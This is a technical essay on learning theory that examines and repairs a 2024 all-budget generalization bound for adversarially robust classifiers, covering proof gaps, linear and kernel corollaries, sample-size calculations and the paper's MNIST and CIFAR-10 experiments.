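The all-budget bound is also useful to a learner who cares about only one input budget. Suppose that every network in a class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, and that analysis after training shows the trained network's constant is at most 4. For ξ = 0.05, the score budget ζ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers the training loss but makes the capacity term 2.5 times as large. Any ζ from 0.2 upwards gives a valid bound on the robust error at ξ = 0.05, so the learner can choose the one that gives the lowest bound. A fixed-budget bound would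 not allow this, because both the constant 4 and the best ζ depend on the data.

### Capping the loss

The proof for one budget follows the same steps as the proof of the margin bound for one ramp. It applies a concentration theorem to the losses, then uses Talagrand's contraction lemma to get from the losses to the scores.

Mohri proves the contraction lemma one training example at a time in the lecture slides *Support Vector Machines*. With the random signs of all the other examples fixed, the remaining sign is plus or minus with equal probability, so averaging over it involves h₁, the best function for a plus, and h₂, the best function for a minus. This example contributes half the difference between their losses. Because the loss has a slope of at most 1/ζ, that contribution is at most half the difference between their scores, divided by ζ. Replacing the loss with the score divided by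 ζ therefore cannot lower the expected value. Repeating this for each example in turn gives the lemma.

The problem arises earlier, when the proof applies the concentration theorem. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, but ℓ_ζ has no upper limit. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and ζ is 0.1, the loss can reach 12, so replacing one training example can move the average by up to 12/m. The confidence term would then have to be 12 times as large, rising from 0.012 to about 0.15 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If the scores are unbounded, this argument gives no bound.

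Capping the loss at 1 solves the problem. Let

ψ_ζ(u) = min(1, ℓ_ζ(u)),

which is 1 up to a margin of ζ, falls in a straight line, and is 0 from 2ζ onwards. It is the ramp loss of width ζ, shifted to the right by ζ. The capped loss lies between 0 and 1, its slope is still at most 1/ζ, and it is still 1 on every example that the adversary can defeat. The proof therefore works for ψ_ζ:

R_ζ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ψ_ζ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2/ζ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

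Since ψ_ζ is never larger than ℓ_ζ, the published fixed-budget bound follows immediately. Capping the loss at 1 is standard. Koltchinskii and Panchenko begin their 2002 proof this way, and the margin loss in Mohri's slides lies between 0 and 1 by definition.

The capped version is also better to quote. At ζ = 0.1, an example with margin −0.5 has an uncapped loss of 7. If 5% of training examples are like this, they add 0.35 to the uncapped bound but only 0.05 to the capped one.

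The uncapped loss is easier to train with because it is convex. It equals twice the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u/(2ζ)), which support vector machines use. Mohri notes that finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is NP-complete as a function of the dimension, so no efficient general method is known. Bertolace and colleagues minimise their convex loss with a linear program for linear classifiers and a second-order cone program for kernel classifiers, and neither requires adversarial examples. A learner can train with ℓ_ζ and then state the bound with ψ_ζ, since the bound holds for every classifier in the class.

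### Where the grid argument breaks

For the all-budget bound, Bertolace and colleagues place score budgets on the grid ζₖ = r/γᵏ and give the k-th bound an extra slack of √(log k / m), as in the 2002 proof. The failure probabilities again add up to at most δ. With the capped loss, this shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H and every k ≥ 1 satisfy

R_ζₖ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ψ_ζₖ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2/ζₖ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log k / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

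The argument is sound so far, but this inequality covers only the budgets on the grid. Any other ζ lies between two neighbours, ζₖ < ζ ≤ ζₖ₋₁. The proof rounds ζ down to ζₖ and then replaces ζₖ with ζ throughout. This is harmless on the right-hand side, as it was for margins, because the capped loss at ζₖ is at most the capped loss at ζ, 2/ζₖ is at most 2γ/ζ, and k is at most log_γ(γr/ζ).

On the left-hand side, however, the substitution turns R_ζₖ(h) into R_ζ(h), which can be larger. An upper bound on the error against a weaker adversary does not limit the error against a stronger one. Rounding down works in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's proof, and in the textbook version that the 2024 proof follows, because the left-hand side there is the ordinary error.

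Suppose r = 1, γ = 2, and the learner wants a bound at ζ = 0.4. The proof rounds 0.4 down to 0.25. Suppose also that 30% of examples have a margin of 0.3, the rest have a margin of 0.9, and the classifier scores some input at exactly zero. Then R_ζ(h) is 0 at a score budget of 0.25 and 30% at 0.4. The grid inequality at 0.25 would hold even if its right-hand side were almost zero, so no statement about 0.4 follows from it alone.

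Without the cap, rounding down also fails on the right-hand side, because the uncapped loss of a misclassified example rises as the budget shrinks. For a margin of −0.5, the loss is 7 at ζ = 0.1 and 12 at ζ = 0.05. The average loss at the rounded budget can therefore exceed the average at the requested budget.

The theorem may still be true, but it lacks a proof that the bound holds for all h and ζ at once. In the example with two margins, the average capped loss at 0.4 is itself about 30% on a typical sample, so the published bound holds there. No correction appears to have been published, and the copy in the University of Southampton's repository is still the first version, from March 2024.

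### Rounding up instead

The obvious remedy is to round the budget up. The grid now has to include r, so let it start there, with r in position 1, r/γ in position 2 and so on. For any ζ in (0, r], take the smallest grid budget that is at least ζ and call it ζ⁺. It satisfies ζ ≤ ζ⁺ < γζ, and its position k is again at most log_γ(γr/ζ). An adversary with score budget ζ⁺ is at least as strong as one with ζ, so

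R_ζ(h) ≤ R_ζ⁺(h).

The inequality now points the right way. On the right-hand side, the capped loss at ζ⁺ is at most the capped loss at γζ, because it increases with the budget, and 2/ζ⁺ is at most 2/ζ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every ζ in (0, r] satisfy

R_ζ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ψ_γζ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2/ζ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log log_γ(γr/ζ) / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

This holds for any class H. The factor γ has moved from the capacity term to the training loss, which now counts examples with margins of up to 2γζ. This can increase the training loss substantially when γ = 2, but the increase is small when γ is close to 1.

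The result has a simple reading. Apart from a slightly larger log-log term, its right-hand side is the published right-hand side, with the capped loss, evaluated at γζ instead of ζ. A reader who distrusts the published bound for some class can therefore still use it with a safety factor. For γ = 1.1, the number that the formula gives at a score budget of 0.11 is a valid bound for 0.10. (With the original grid, which starts at r/γ, this is exactly true for every ζ up to r/γ.)

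### Rescaling the classifier

For many classes even the safety factor is unnecessary. If a learner multiplies all scores and the score budget by the same number s > 0, nothing of substance changes. The adversary can make the same replacements as before, and the same ones succeed. The ratio of margin to budget also stays the same, and the loss depends only on this ratio. Hence

R_sζ(sh) = R_ζ(h)  and  ψ_sζ(s·u) = ψ_ζ(u).

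Suppose that H is closed under shrinking, meaning that if it contains h, it also contains sh for every s between 0 and 1. Take any h in H and any ζ in (0, r], and let ζₖ be the grid budget just below ζ, as in the original proof. Choose s = ζₖ/ζ, which is less than 1 and at least 1/γ. The shrunken classifier sh belongs to H, so the grid inequality at ζₖ holds for it too:

R_ζₖ(sh) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ψ_ζₖ(s·yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2/ζₖ) ℜₘ(H) + √( log k / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

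Because ζₖ = sζ, the left-hand side is R_ζ(h), and the training loss is the average of ψ_ζ(yᵢh(xᵢ)). Both now refer to the budget the learner asked for. Replacing 2/ζₖ by 2γ/ζ and k by log_γ(γr/ζ), as before, gives exactly the published bound for the capped loss, and therefore also for the uncapped one.

The repaired proof needs no new probability estimate because the grid inequality already covers every classifier in H. It applies the inequality to a copy of h scaled down by a factor s, instead of to h itself as in the original proof. In the case with ζ = 0.4 and a grid budget of 0.25, s is 0.625. Scaling reduces an example's margin from 0.3 to 0.1875, which is below 0.25, so the grid inequality now counts that example as vulnerable.

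Rescaling usually gives a smaller bound than rounding up. Suppose 10,000 training margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ℜₘ(H) = 0.01. The table gives the training loss plus the capacity term at ζ = 0.2, leaving out the log-log and confidence terms, which are the same for both methods.

| Grid ratio γ | Rounding up | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
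| 1.1 | 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 | 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.41 |

Rounding up can give a smaller bound if the training margins are large. When they are all at least 0.8, both training losses are zero for γ = 2, and the capacity term is 0.10 instead of 0.20. But if the class is closed under shrinking, the published bound at ζ = 0.4 gives the same 0.10, and it also applies at 0.2 because the error there is no higher than at 0.4. For such classes, the published bound gives everything that rounding up gives, except at budgets between r/γ and r.

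### How far the repair reaches

Linear classifiers with an upper limit on the norm of their weights are closed under shrinking, because multiplying the weights by s cannot increase their norm. The same holds for kernel classifiers with an upper limit on their norm, and for neural networks whose last layer is linear and has only upper limits on its weights and bias.

Some networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant have a last layer of norm exactly 1, so their class H is not closed under shrinking. The learner can still get the published bound by adding the shrunken classifiers to H, provided that this does not increase its Rademacher complexity. Fix a sample and a set of random signs, and let Z be the best agreement with the signs that any function in H reaches. Shrinking the functions by a factor s changes the best agreement to sZ, which is no better than Z if Z is positive or zero, so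 the additions then have no effect. Z is never negative if H contains the zero function, or if it contains −h whenever it contains h. Most networks of this kind meet the second condition, because reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and bias turns h into −h.

The remaining classes are unusual. An example is a class in which every function gives a large positive score to almost every input. There Z can be negative, and the larger class, with factors s between 1/γ and 1, can have a higher complexity. The increase is at most (1 − 1/γ) times the expected size of Z when it is negative (counting it as zero otherwise). Z is at least the agreement of any one fixed function h₀ in H, which is a symmetric random quantity of typical size c/√m, where c is the root-mean-square score of h₀. The increase in complexity is therefore at most (1 − 1/γ)·c/(2√m). Multiplying by 2γ/ζ shows that, for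 every class, the published bound holds with one more term on the right:

(γ − 1)·c / (ζ√m).

For γ = 1.1, c = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this term is 0.01. So the flaw in the proof barely changes the theorem's numbers if the grid is fine.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers h(x) = a·x + b, Bertolace and colleagues add a constant 1 to each input and write x⁺ = (x, 1) and w = (a, b), so that h(x) = w·x⁺. If ‖x⁺‖ ≤ u for every input and the dual norm of w is at most v, the score changes by at most v per unit of input change. Putting ζ = vξ into the theorem, together with a complexity of at most uv/√m, gives a bound in terms of the input budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, all such classifiers and all ξ in (0, r/v] satisfy

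R_vξ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ_vξ(yᵢ w·xᵢ⁺) + 2γu/(ξ√m) + √( log log_γ(γr/(vξ)) / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

The limit on the weights has cancelled from the capacity term, which now depends on u/ξ, the ratio of the input size to the budget. The dimension does not appear in it. Rounding causes no problem because the class is closed under shrinking.

This corollary also needs correcting, because the paper states the complexity bound uv/√m for every norm and its dual when the argument works only for the Euclidean norm. The main step in Mohri's Euclidean version is to expand the squared length of Σᵢσᵢxᵢ, and other norms have no such expansion. The cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) average to zero because the signs are independent, leaving only the m squared lengths.

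When the budget limits each coordinate separately, as it usually does for images, u limits the largest coordinate and v the sum of the absolute weights. The standard bound for this pair is

ℜₘ(H) ≤ uv · √( 2 log(2(d + 1)) / m ),

where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the extra factor is about 4.2. The loss is real, because if every coordinate is an independent random sign, the true complexity is about 3.7 times the value in the paper. So the capacity term for such budgets should be about four times as large as published, and it does depend on the dimension, although only through the square root of a logarithm.

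The published value can fail completely when the roles of the two norms are reversed. Suppose u limits the sum of the absolute input coordinates and v limits the largest weight. If each training input is nonzero in a different coordinate, the learner can set each weight separately to match any pattern of random signs. The complexity then stays roughly constant until the examples outnumber the coordinates.

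Bertolace and colleagues also give a version for affine functions with unbounded weights. They replace the Rademacher complexity with √( 2(d + 1) log(em/(d + 1)) / m ), a bound based on the VC dimension, which is d + 1. But that bound applies to classifiers with outputs of ±1, and the theorem requires the complexity of the real-valued scores. Multiplying all scores by a thousand makes their complexity a thousand times larger without changing the VC dimension.

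A counterexample shows that this version is false. Take 1,000 training points in general position in 999 dimensions and label them by tossing coins. Some affine function gives every training point a margin of exactly 2,000. For r = ζ = 1,000, this function's training loss is zero. With γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the capacity term is 0.006, the log-log term is zero and the confidence term is 0.043, so the bound on the error is about 5%. New examples are also labeled by coin toss, so the true error is 50%. An all-budget bound for linear classifiers therefore needs a limit on the weights.

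### Kernels

A kernel classifier maps each input x to a vector Φ(x), often in an infinite-dimensional space, and applies a linear classifier w there. The learner needs only the inner products K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), so it never computes Φ(x) itself. By the representer theorem, the best w with a limited norm is a weighted sum of the vectors of the m training points, so the learner only has to choose m weights.

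If K(x, x) ≤ u² for all inputs and ‖w‖ ≤ v, the complexity is again at most uv/√m. The norm in this space comes from an inner product, so the square can be expanded as before. Bertolace and colleagues state the result as a comparison between the lowest robust error in the class and the lowest average training loss. The theorem itself is more useful because it bounds the robust error of the particular classifier the learner has trained.

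The corollary uses only the score budget, so the learner still has to find the input budget to which it corresponds. For the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2τ²)), the squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is 2 − 2K(x, x′), which is at most ‖x − x′‖²/τ². The score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most v/τ, and ζ = vξ/τ. As K(x, x) = 1, the capacity term becomes

2γτ/(ξ√m).

The kernel's width τ replaces the input size u. A wider kernel makes the score smoother, but this bound already includes that advantage in the conversion from ξ to ζ. At a given ξ, a narrow kernel has a smaller capacity term but a larger score budget, so more training examples are likely to have margins below 2ζ.

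### More than two classes

With k classes, the margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Bertolace and colleagues keep the form of the bound and multiply the capacity term by k, so that it becomes (2kγ/ζ) ℜₘ(H). If ℜₘ(H) is of order 1/√m and the margins stay the same, keeping this term constant as k grows takes a number of examples proportional to k². Bertolace and colleagues conclude that the sample size must grow linearly with k, but that would be true if the term shrank like 1/m.

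ζ must bound the change in the *margin*. If an adversary can move each score by up to 1, it can lower the true class's score by 1 and raise a rival's by 1, which reduces the margin by 2. An example with margin 1.5 can then be misclassified, although its loss at ζ = 1 is only 0.5. The learner should therefore use a Lipschitz constant for the margin, which can be up to twice the constant for a single score.

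The other is the complexity ℜₘ(H), which the proof computes from the scores of the correct classes alone. These can be much simpler than the margins. Suppose that every example belongs to class 1 and every function in H gives class 1 a score of zero, while the scores for class 2 are unrestricted. The complexity of the correct scores is then zero, so the bound has no capacity term. Yet some function in H gives class 2 a very low score on each training input and a positive score everywhere else, so it has no training loss but is wrong on almost every fresh input. The complexity has to cover the scores of every class, and the standard argument then gives a factor of 2k instead of k. With these two changes, the multi-class bound holds at every score budget up to r if H is closed under shrinking, because shrinking all the scores shrinks the margins by the same factor.

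## What the all-budget bound costs, and whether the log-log term is needed

The constants in an all-budget bound matter because, depending on the grid ratio, covering every budget can take four times as many examples as covering one, or only about a quarter more. Bertolace and colleagues, however, consider the extra sample size small because it changes only constants and not the order of growth.

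### Solving for the sample size

Take linear classifiers whose inputs and weights have Euclidean length at most 1. Then ℜₘ(H) is at most 1/√m, and the score budget ζ equals the input budget ξ. This class is closed under shrinking, so the published all-budget bound holds for it. Write ε for the allowed excess, which is how far the bound may lie above the average training loss. Every term in the excess is proportional to 1/√m, so the bounds are easy to solve for m. For one budget,

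m = ( 2/ζ + √(log(1/δ)/2) )² / ε²,

and for all budgets up to r,

m = ( 2γ/ζ + √(log log_γ(γr/ζ)) + √(log(2/δ)/2) )² / ε².

The table gives the three terms inside the brackets and the resulting sample sizes for r = 1, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| Bound | Capacity | Log-log | Confidence | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget | 20.0 | none | 1.22 | 45,046 |
| All budgets, γ = 2 | 40.0 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 181,203 |
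| All budgets, γ = 1.1 | 22.0 | 1.80 | 1.36 | 63,273 |
| All budgets, γ = 1.01 | 20.2 | 2.33 | 1.36 | 57,085 |
| All budgets, γ = 1.001 | 20.0 | 2.78 | 1.36 | 58,374 |

With γ = 2, the sample is four times as large as for one budget, and nearly all of the increase comes from the doubled capacity term. Dropping the log-log term would remove only about 10,000 of the 181,203 examples. A finer grid eliminates most of the increase. At the best ratio here, about 1.01, the sample is 27% larger than for one budget. Most of that 27% comes from the log-log term, since without it the learner would need about 46,500 examples. An even finer grid makes the sample slightly larger, because the log-log term then grows faster than the capacity term shrinks.

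The learner has to choose the ratio γ before seeing the data, but in this example any value between 1.001 and 1.05 gives a sample size within about 4% of the best one.

### Smaller budgets

The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

| Score budget ζ | One budget | All budgets, γ = 2 | All budgets, γ = 1.01 | Extra cost, γ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,729 | 10,385 | 5,568 | 104% |
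| 0.1 | 45,046 | 181,203 | 57,085 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 4.05 million | 16.2 million | 4.24 million | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 400 million | 1.60 billion | 410 million | 2.3% |

As ζ falls, the total sample size grows like 1/ζ², while the relative increase needed to cover all budgets shrinks. For very small budgets, the ratio of the all-budget sample size to the single-budget one approaches γ², which is 4 for γ = 2 and 1.02 for γ = 1.01. At ζ = 0.5 the relative increase is large because the single-budget sample is so small.

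Bertolace and colleagues give a sample size of order (1/ε²) · log(2/δ) for linear classifiers. This expression omits ζ, which affects the sample size far more than δ does. In the example with γ = 1.01, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the sample size from 57,085 to about 60,400, while cutting ζ by the same factor raises it to 410 million.

A learner would not need to collect 410 million examples to get a bound at ζ = 0.001, since the bound at ζ = 0.1 also applies there. The large sample sizes show only that the bound at very small budgets is useless by itself.

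### When the bound is informative

The guaranteed error is the excess plus the average capped loss on the training examples. The capped loss is 1 for margins up to ζ and 0 from 2ζ onwards. Suppose the learner has 57,085 examples and ζ = 0.1. If every training margin is 0.2, the guaranteed error is 10%. If every margin is 0.15, it is 60%, even though no attack within the budget succeeds on any training example. If every margin is 0.1, the bound exceeds 100%.

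In the class above, no margin can exceed 1, so the training loss can be zero only for ζ up to 0.5. Even that limit is unrealistic, because a margin of 1 requires the input to equal the weight vector or its negative, so all positive examples would have to be the same point.

This affects Bertolace and colleagues' comparison of robust and ordinary learning. They set γ = ζ = r > 1, which makes the log-log term zero and the capacity term 2ℜₘ(H). This is twice the capacity term in their bound for ordinary error, so they conclude that robustness changes the sample size only by a constant. But for the class above, every example has a capped loss of 1 at such budgets. Longer weights would allow larger margins, but they raise ℜₘ(H) in the same proportion. Margins of 2ζ require weights of length at least 2ζ, and with ℜₘ(H) = 2ζ/√m the capacity term becomes 4γ/√m. Their comparison leaves out this growth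 because it treats ℜₘ(H) as fixed while the budget increases.

### Settings that make the bound empty

To turn the theorem into a training method, Bertolace and colleagues scale the inputs so that no coordinate exceeds 1, limit the sum of the absolute weights to 1, and consider what they call a powerful adversary, with ξ = r = 1. No score can then exceed 1 in absolute value, so the loss of every example is at least 2 − 1 = 1, and the training loss alone makes the bound useless.

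They also set γ = √m/2, which makes the capacity term in their formula, 2γ/√m, exactly 1 for every sample size. With 12,665 examples, the size of one of their training sets, γ is about 56. Setting γ = 1.01 instead would have made the term 0.018, or 0.07 with the correct complexity bound for this pair of norms, which is about four times as large. The full bound guarantees only that the robust error is at most 2 plus a confidence term. The version for kernel classifiers has the same problem, because they set the input and weight limits, the score budget, and r all to 1.

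Even a better proof could not give a useful guarantee in these settings, because an adversary who can change every coordinate by 1 can turn every image into the all-zero image. Whatever label the classifier gives that image is wrong for one of the two classes. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least the smaller class's share, which is one half if the classes are equally common.

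The training program also degenerates at ξ = 1, as it does at every budget from 0.5 upwards. No margin is large enough there for the uncapped loss to reach zero, so the average loss it minimises is a linear function of the weights. Because the absolute sum of the weights is limited, one best solution lies at a corner of the allowed region, with all the weight on a single coordinate. The classifier then uses only one pixel, or none if that coordinate is the added constant. The kernel version has a less extreme solution, which compares an input's average similarity to each of the two classes. At budgets below 0.5, some losses can reach zero, and the linear program can combine many pixels.

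### The 2024 experiments

Bertolace and colleagues tested linear classifiers on four two-class tasks. Two used handwritten digits from MNIST (0 against 1, and 3 against 8), and two used CIFAR-10 photographs (airplanes against dogs, and cats against dogs). The training sets had between 10,000 and 12,665 images, and the test sets had about 2,000. The researchers compared their method with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training, and measured accuracy on test images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. This attack moves every pixel by ξ, in a single step, in the direction that increases the loss.

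This one-step attack is exact for a linear classifier because it moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, which is the worst change within the budget. The measured accuracy is therefore the true robust accuracy on the test set. The same attack is often too weak to test a neural network.

The new method and adversarial training both did very well on 0 against 1, though adversarial training was slightly ahead under stronger attacks. The new method was clearly best on 3 against 8 and also led on airplanes against dogs. Cats against dogs is too hard for a linear classifier, and ordinary training was no better than chance even without an attack. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a solver found the optimum for the new method, while the competing gradient-based methods trained for ten passes over the data from a single random seed.

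A second test measured how well the classifiers withstand random perturbations. The table gives the mean scores, in percent, where higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary, ξ = 0.05 | New method, ξ = 0.05 | Ordinary, ξ = 0.20 | New method, ξ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1 | 99.95 | 99.91 | 99.94 | 99.52 |
| 3 against 8 | 96.74 | 95.96 | 96.64 | 85.99 |
| Airplane against dog | 68.73 | 83.01 | 68.69 | 71.58 |
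| Cat against dog | 51.70 | 61.21 | 51.74 | 56.21 |

Bertolace and colleagues say the two methods are comparable on tasks where attacks are difficult, and that theirs is much more robust on the photographs. On 3 against 8, however, the ordinary classifier leads by more than ten points at ξ = 0.20. This is consistent with the results under attack, because random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels. An ordinary classifier can therefore withstand random changes and still fail against an adversary.

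None of these experiments tests the theorem. Bertolace and colleagues report no value of the bound for any trained classifier, so readers cannot compare a guaranteed error with a measured one. Changing the budget also generally changes the classifier, because the linear program takes ξ as an input. Testing the all-budget claim would involve training one classifier, computing the bound over a range of budgets, and plotting the bound and the measured robust error at each budget.

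The training set for 0 against 1 allows a rough estimate of what such a test would find. With 12,665 images of 784 pixels, γ = 1.01, r = 1 and the correct complexity bound, the excess is above 1 at ξ = 0.05, about 0.72 at 0.1 and about 0.38 at 0.2. A larger budget reduces it further, but the margins limit how far. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two images differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so the margins of a 0 and a 1 add up to at most 1. Both classes can therefore reach a margin of 0.5 at best, and the training loss can be zero only up to ξ = 0.25. The excess there is about 0.31, so even with ideal digits the theorem could not guarantee an error below roughly 31% on a task where the measured accuracy is excellent. The true complexity on digit images may be lower than the general bound, which would lower this figure.

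### Margin bounds without a log-log term

The log-log term comes from the grid, so it is natural to ask whether another proof could avoid it. For the ordinary error of linear classifiers, one does. Suppose that the inputs have Euclidean length at most 1 and the weights have length exactly 1, and write E for the share of training examples with margin at most θ. Larsen and Schalburg prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier and every θ between 1/√m and 1 satisfy

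P( y·h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ E + c · [ √( E · ( ln(e/E)/(θ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m ) ) + ln(eθ²m)/(θ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m ]

for some constant c. The learner can choose θ after seeing the data, yet the bound has no log-log term.

An earlier result shows that it has the right form. Grønlund and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, proved a similar upper bound with ln m in place of ln(e/E), together with a lower bound. For almost any margin level θ and any target share τ, there is a distribution on which, with constant probability, some classifier has at most a share τ of its training margins at or below θ while its true error exceeds its share E by at least a constant times

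√( τ · ln(e/τ)/(θ²m) ) + ln(θ²m)/(θ²m).

This lower bound applies to a single θ, which the learner may fix in advance. The upper bound covers all θ at once and matches the lower bound up to a constant, so choosing the margin level afterwards worsens the bound by at most a constant factor.

Larsen and Schalburg use a grid that splits both the margin levels and the error levels into intervals whose endpoints double. They divide the failure probability differently from Koltchinskii and Panchenko, who gave the k-th grid point a share proportional to 1/k². Larsen and Schalburg let the shares fall exponentially in 1/θ², where θ is the margin level, so a margin level of 0.1 gets a share of order e^(−100). The logarithm of the share has size about 1/θ², and after division by m it adds a term of size 1/(θ²m). The bound already contains a term of that size because of the capacity of the class, so the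 constant c absorbs the addition.

The same idea removes the log-log term from the 2024 bound. For ℜₘ(H) = 1/√m, r = 1 and γ = 2, the log-log term is at most 11.4% of the capacity term for any ζ, so raising the capacity factor from 4/ζ to 4.5/ζ makes it unnecessary at every budget. The new bound is slightly higher than the old one, so the change has no practical benefit, but it shows that the log-log term comes from a choice in the proof and is not an additional term that covering all budgets requires.

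It is hard to say how much Larsen and Schalburg's bound improves actual guarantees, because c is unspecified. Their bound is better when E is small. They note that a bound based on Rademacher complexity already has the optimal form when a constant share of the training examples have margin at most θ.

### Keeping the ramp width separate from the budget

In the 2024 bound, ζ is both the adversary's power and the width of the ramp over which the loss falls from 1 to 0. The factor 1/ζ in the capacity term comes only from the ramp width. The two need not be equal, and Awasthi and colleagues separate them in their bound for a single budget. The following derivation separates them for all budgets at once. It adapts a step that Koltchinskii and Panchenko used in 2002 to cover all thresholds of a margin distribution, but it is not itself a published theorem.

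Fix a ramp width θ and a largest score budget r in advance. Instead of treating each budget as a separate problem, put the budget into the class of functions. The new class contains, for every h in H and every ζ between 0 and r, the function

(x, y) ↦ y·h(x) − ζ.

To find its Rademacher complexity, multiply by random signs and take the best function. The sum splits into one part that depends only on h and another that depends only on ζ. The first part gives ℜₘ(H). In the second part, ζ multiplies minus the sum of the m signs, so the best choice is ζ = r when that sum is negative and ζ = 0 otherwise. By the same calculation as for the penalty on linear classifiers at a fixed budget, this adds at most

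r/(2√m)

to the complexity. The ramp loss φ_θ lies between 0 and 1 and has slope at most 1/θ, and φ_θ(y·h(x) − ζ) is 1 whenever the margin is at most ζ. The argument for a single ramp then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H and every ζ in [0, r] satisfy

R_ζ(h) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ φ_θ(yᵢh(xᵢ) − ζ) + (2/θ) ℜₘ(H) + r/(θ√m) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ).

This bound has no log-log term or 1/ζ factor, and its proof uses no grid of budgets. It covers ζ = 0, the case without an adversary. It also holds for any class H, even one that is not closed under shrinking, because no step of the proof rounds the budget.

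The new term r/(θ√m) grows in proportion to r, so a needlessly large range increases the number of examples required. In the linear example with θ = ζ = 0.1, where the training loss is the same as in the 2024 bound, a range up to r = 1 requires about 97,500 examples, compared with 57,085 for the 2024 bound with γ = 1.01. A range up to 0.1 requires about 49,400, only 10% more than a single budget.

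A learner who also wants to choose θ after training can use a grid of widths. Rounding θ down is harmless here, as in the original margin bounds, because R_ζ(h) does not depend on θ. For θ up to 1, the terms after the training loss become

(2γ/θ) · ( ℜₘ(H) + r/(2√m) ) + √( log log_γ(γ/θ) / m ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).

The log-log term returns, but it now accounts for the choice of width rather than budget. Setting θ = ζ gives the capped form of the 2024 bound plus the term with r.

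The main gain is for budgets above half the typical margin. The table shows how many examples are needed to guarantee a robust error of at most 10% when every training margin is 0.3, for the linear class with r = 0.3, γ = 1.01 and δ = 0.05. The figures for the 2024 bound use its value at a larger budget whenever that value is lower.

| Score budget ζ | 2024 bound | Separate width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28,500 | 12,800 |
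| 0.10 | 28,500 | 23,200 |
| 0.15 | 28,500 | 36,600 |
| 0.20 | impossible | 72,500 |
| 0.25 | impossible | 252,000 |

At ζ = 0.2, every example has a 2024 loss of 2 − 0.3/0.2 = 0.5, so no amount of data can bring the guarantee below 50%. With a separate width, the learner sets θ to 0.1, which makes the training loss zero. The 2024 bound needs fewer examples only near ζ = 0.15, where its built-in width happens to be right.

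### What this means for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the fixed-budget bound of Awasthi and colleagues already covers every smaller budget, although they do not state it this way. Their bound on the extra complexity uses only the largest possible value of the penalty ξ‖w‖\*, which does not change when ξ can take any value from 0 to the maximum budget. Their theorem for the maximum budget therefore holds for the whole range with no extra examples, and for each smaller budget the learner uses the corresponding worst-case training margins. When the norms match, the added term equals r/(2√m), where r = ξv and v is the limit on the weights.

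Awasthi and colleagues also show that the complexity at a single budget is at least the added term divided by √2, so no upper bound on it can be much smaller than that term. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise splits the complexity of regularised linear classifiers into a standard part and a part that grows with the budget and depends on the dual norm.

For Euclidean budgets, a small trick extends Larsen and Schalburg's theorem to robust error. This too is a derivation and not a published result. A linear classifier with weights w of length 1 has robust error P( y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ ξ ). Append −y to each input and ξ to the weights. The margin of the extended classifier is then

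y · ( ⟨w, x⟩ − ξy ) = y⟨w, x⟩ − ξ,

because y² = 1. Its ordinary error is exactly the robust error of the original classifier at budget ξ. No real classifier could use an input that contains the label, but the theorem holds for any distribution of inputs and labels, including this one. For budgets up to 1, the extended inputs and weights have length at most √2, so rescaling them to the required lengths changes margins by at most a factor of 2. The result is Larsen and Schalburg's bound with a larger constant, for all classifiers, all budgets up to 1 and all widths from 2/√m to 1 simultaneously. In place of E it uses the share of training examples with margin at most ξ + θ. Neither choice, of budget or of width, adds a log-log term.

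### Where a double logarithm is unavoidable

All of these bounds allow the same absolute error, in percentage points, whether the robust error is 1% or 50%. One might hope for a tighter bound when the robust error is low, because sampling error is smaller for rare events. With 10,000 examples and a classifier fixed in advance, the share of vulnerable examples has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points if the robust error is 50%, but only 0.1 if it is 1%.

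For a fixed classifier and all margin thresholds together, an absolute bound takes no double logarithm. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical result on sample distributions, gives an error of √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) at every threshold, or about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, asked whether the error can instead follow the standard deviation at each threshold. Write F(t) for the true probability of a margin of at most t, and σ(t) = √(F(t)(1 − F(t))). They prove that the sample share is within σ(t)√Δ of F(t), at every t with σ(t)² ≥ Δ, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−cΔm), provided that Δ is at least a constant times

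log log m / m.

Δ could be as small as a constant over m for a single threshold, but Bartl and Mendelson show that the log log m term is necessary when the bound must cover all thresholds.

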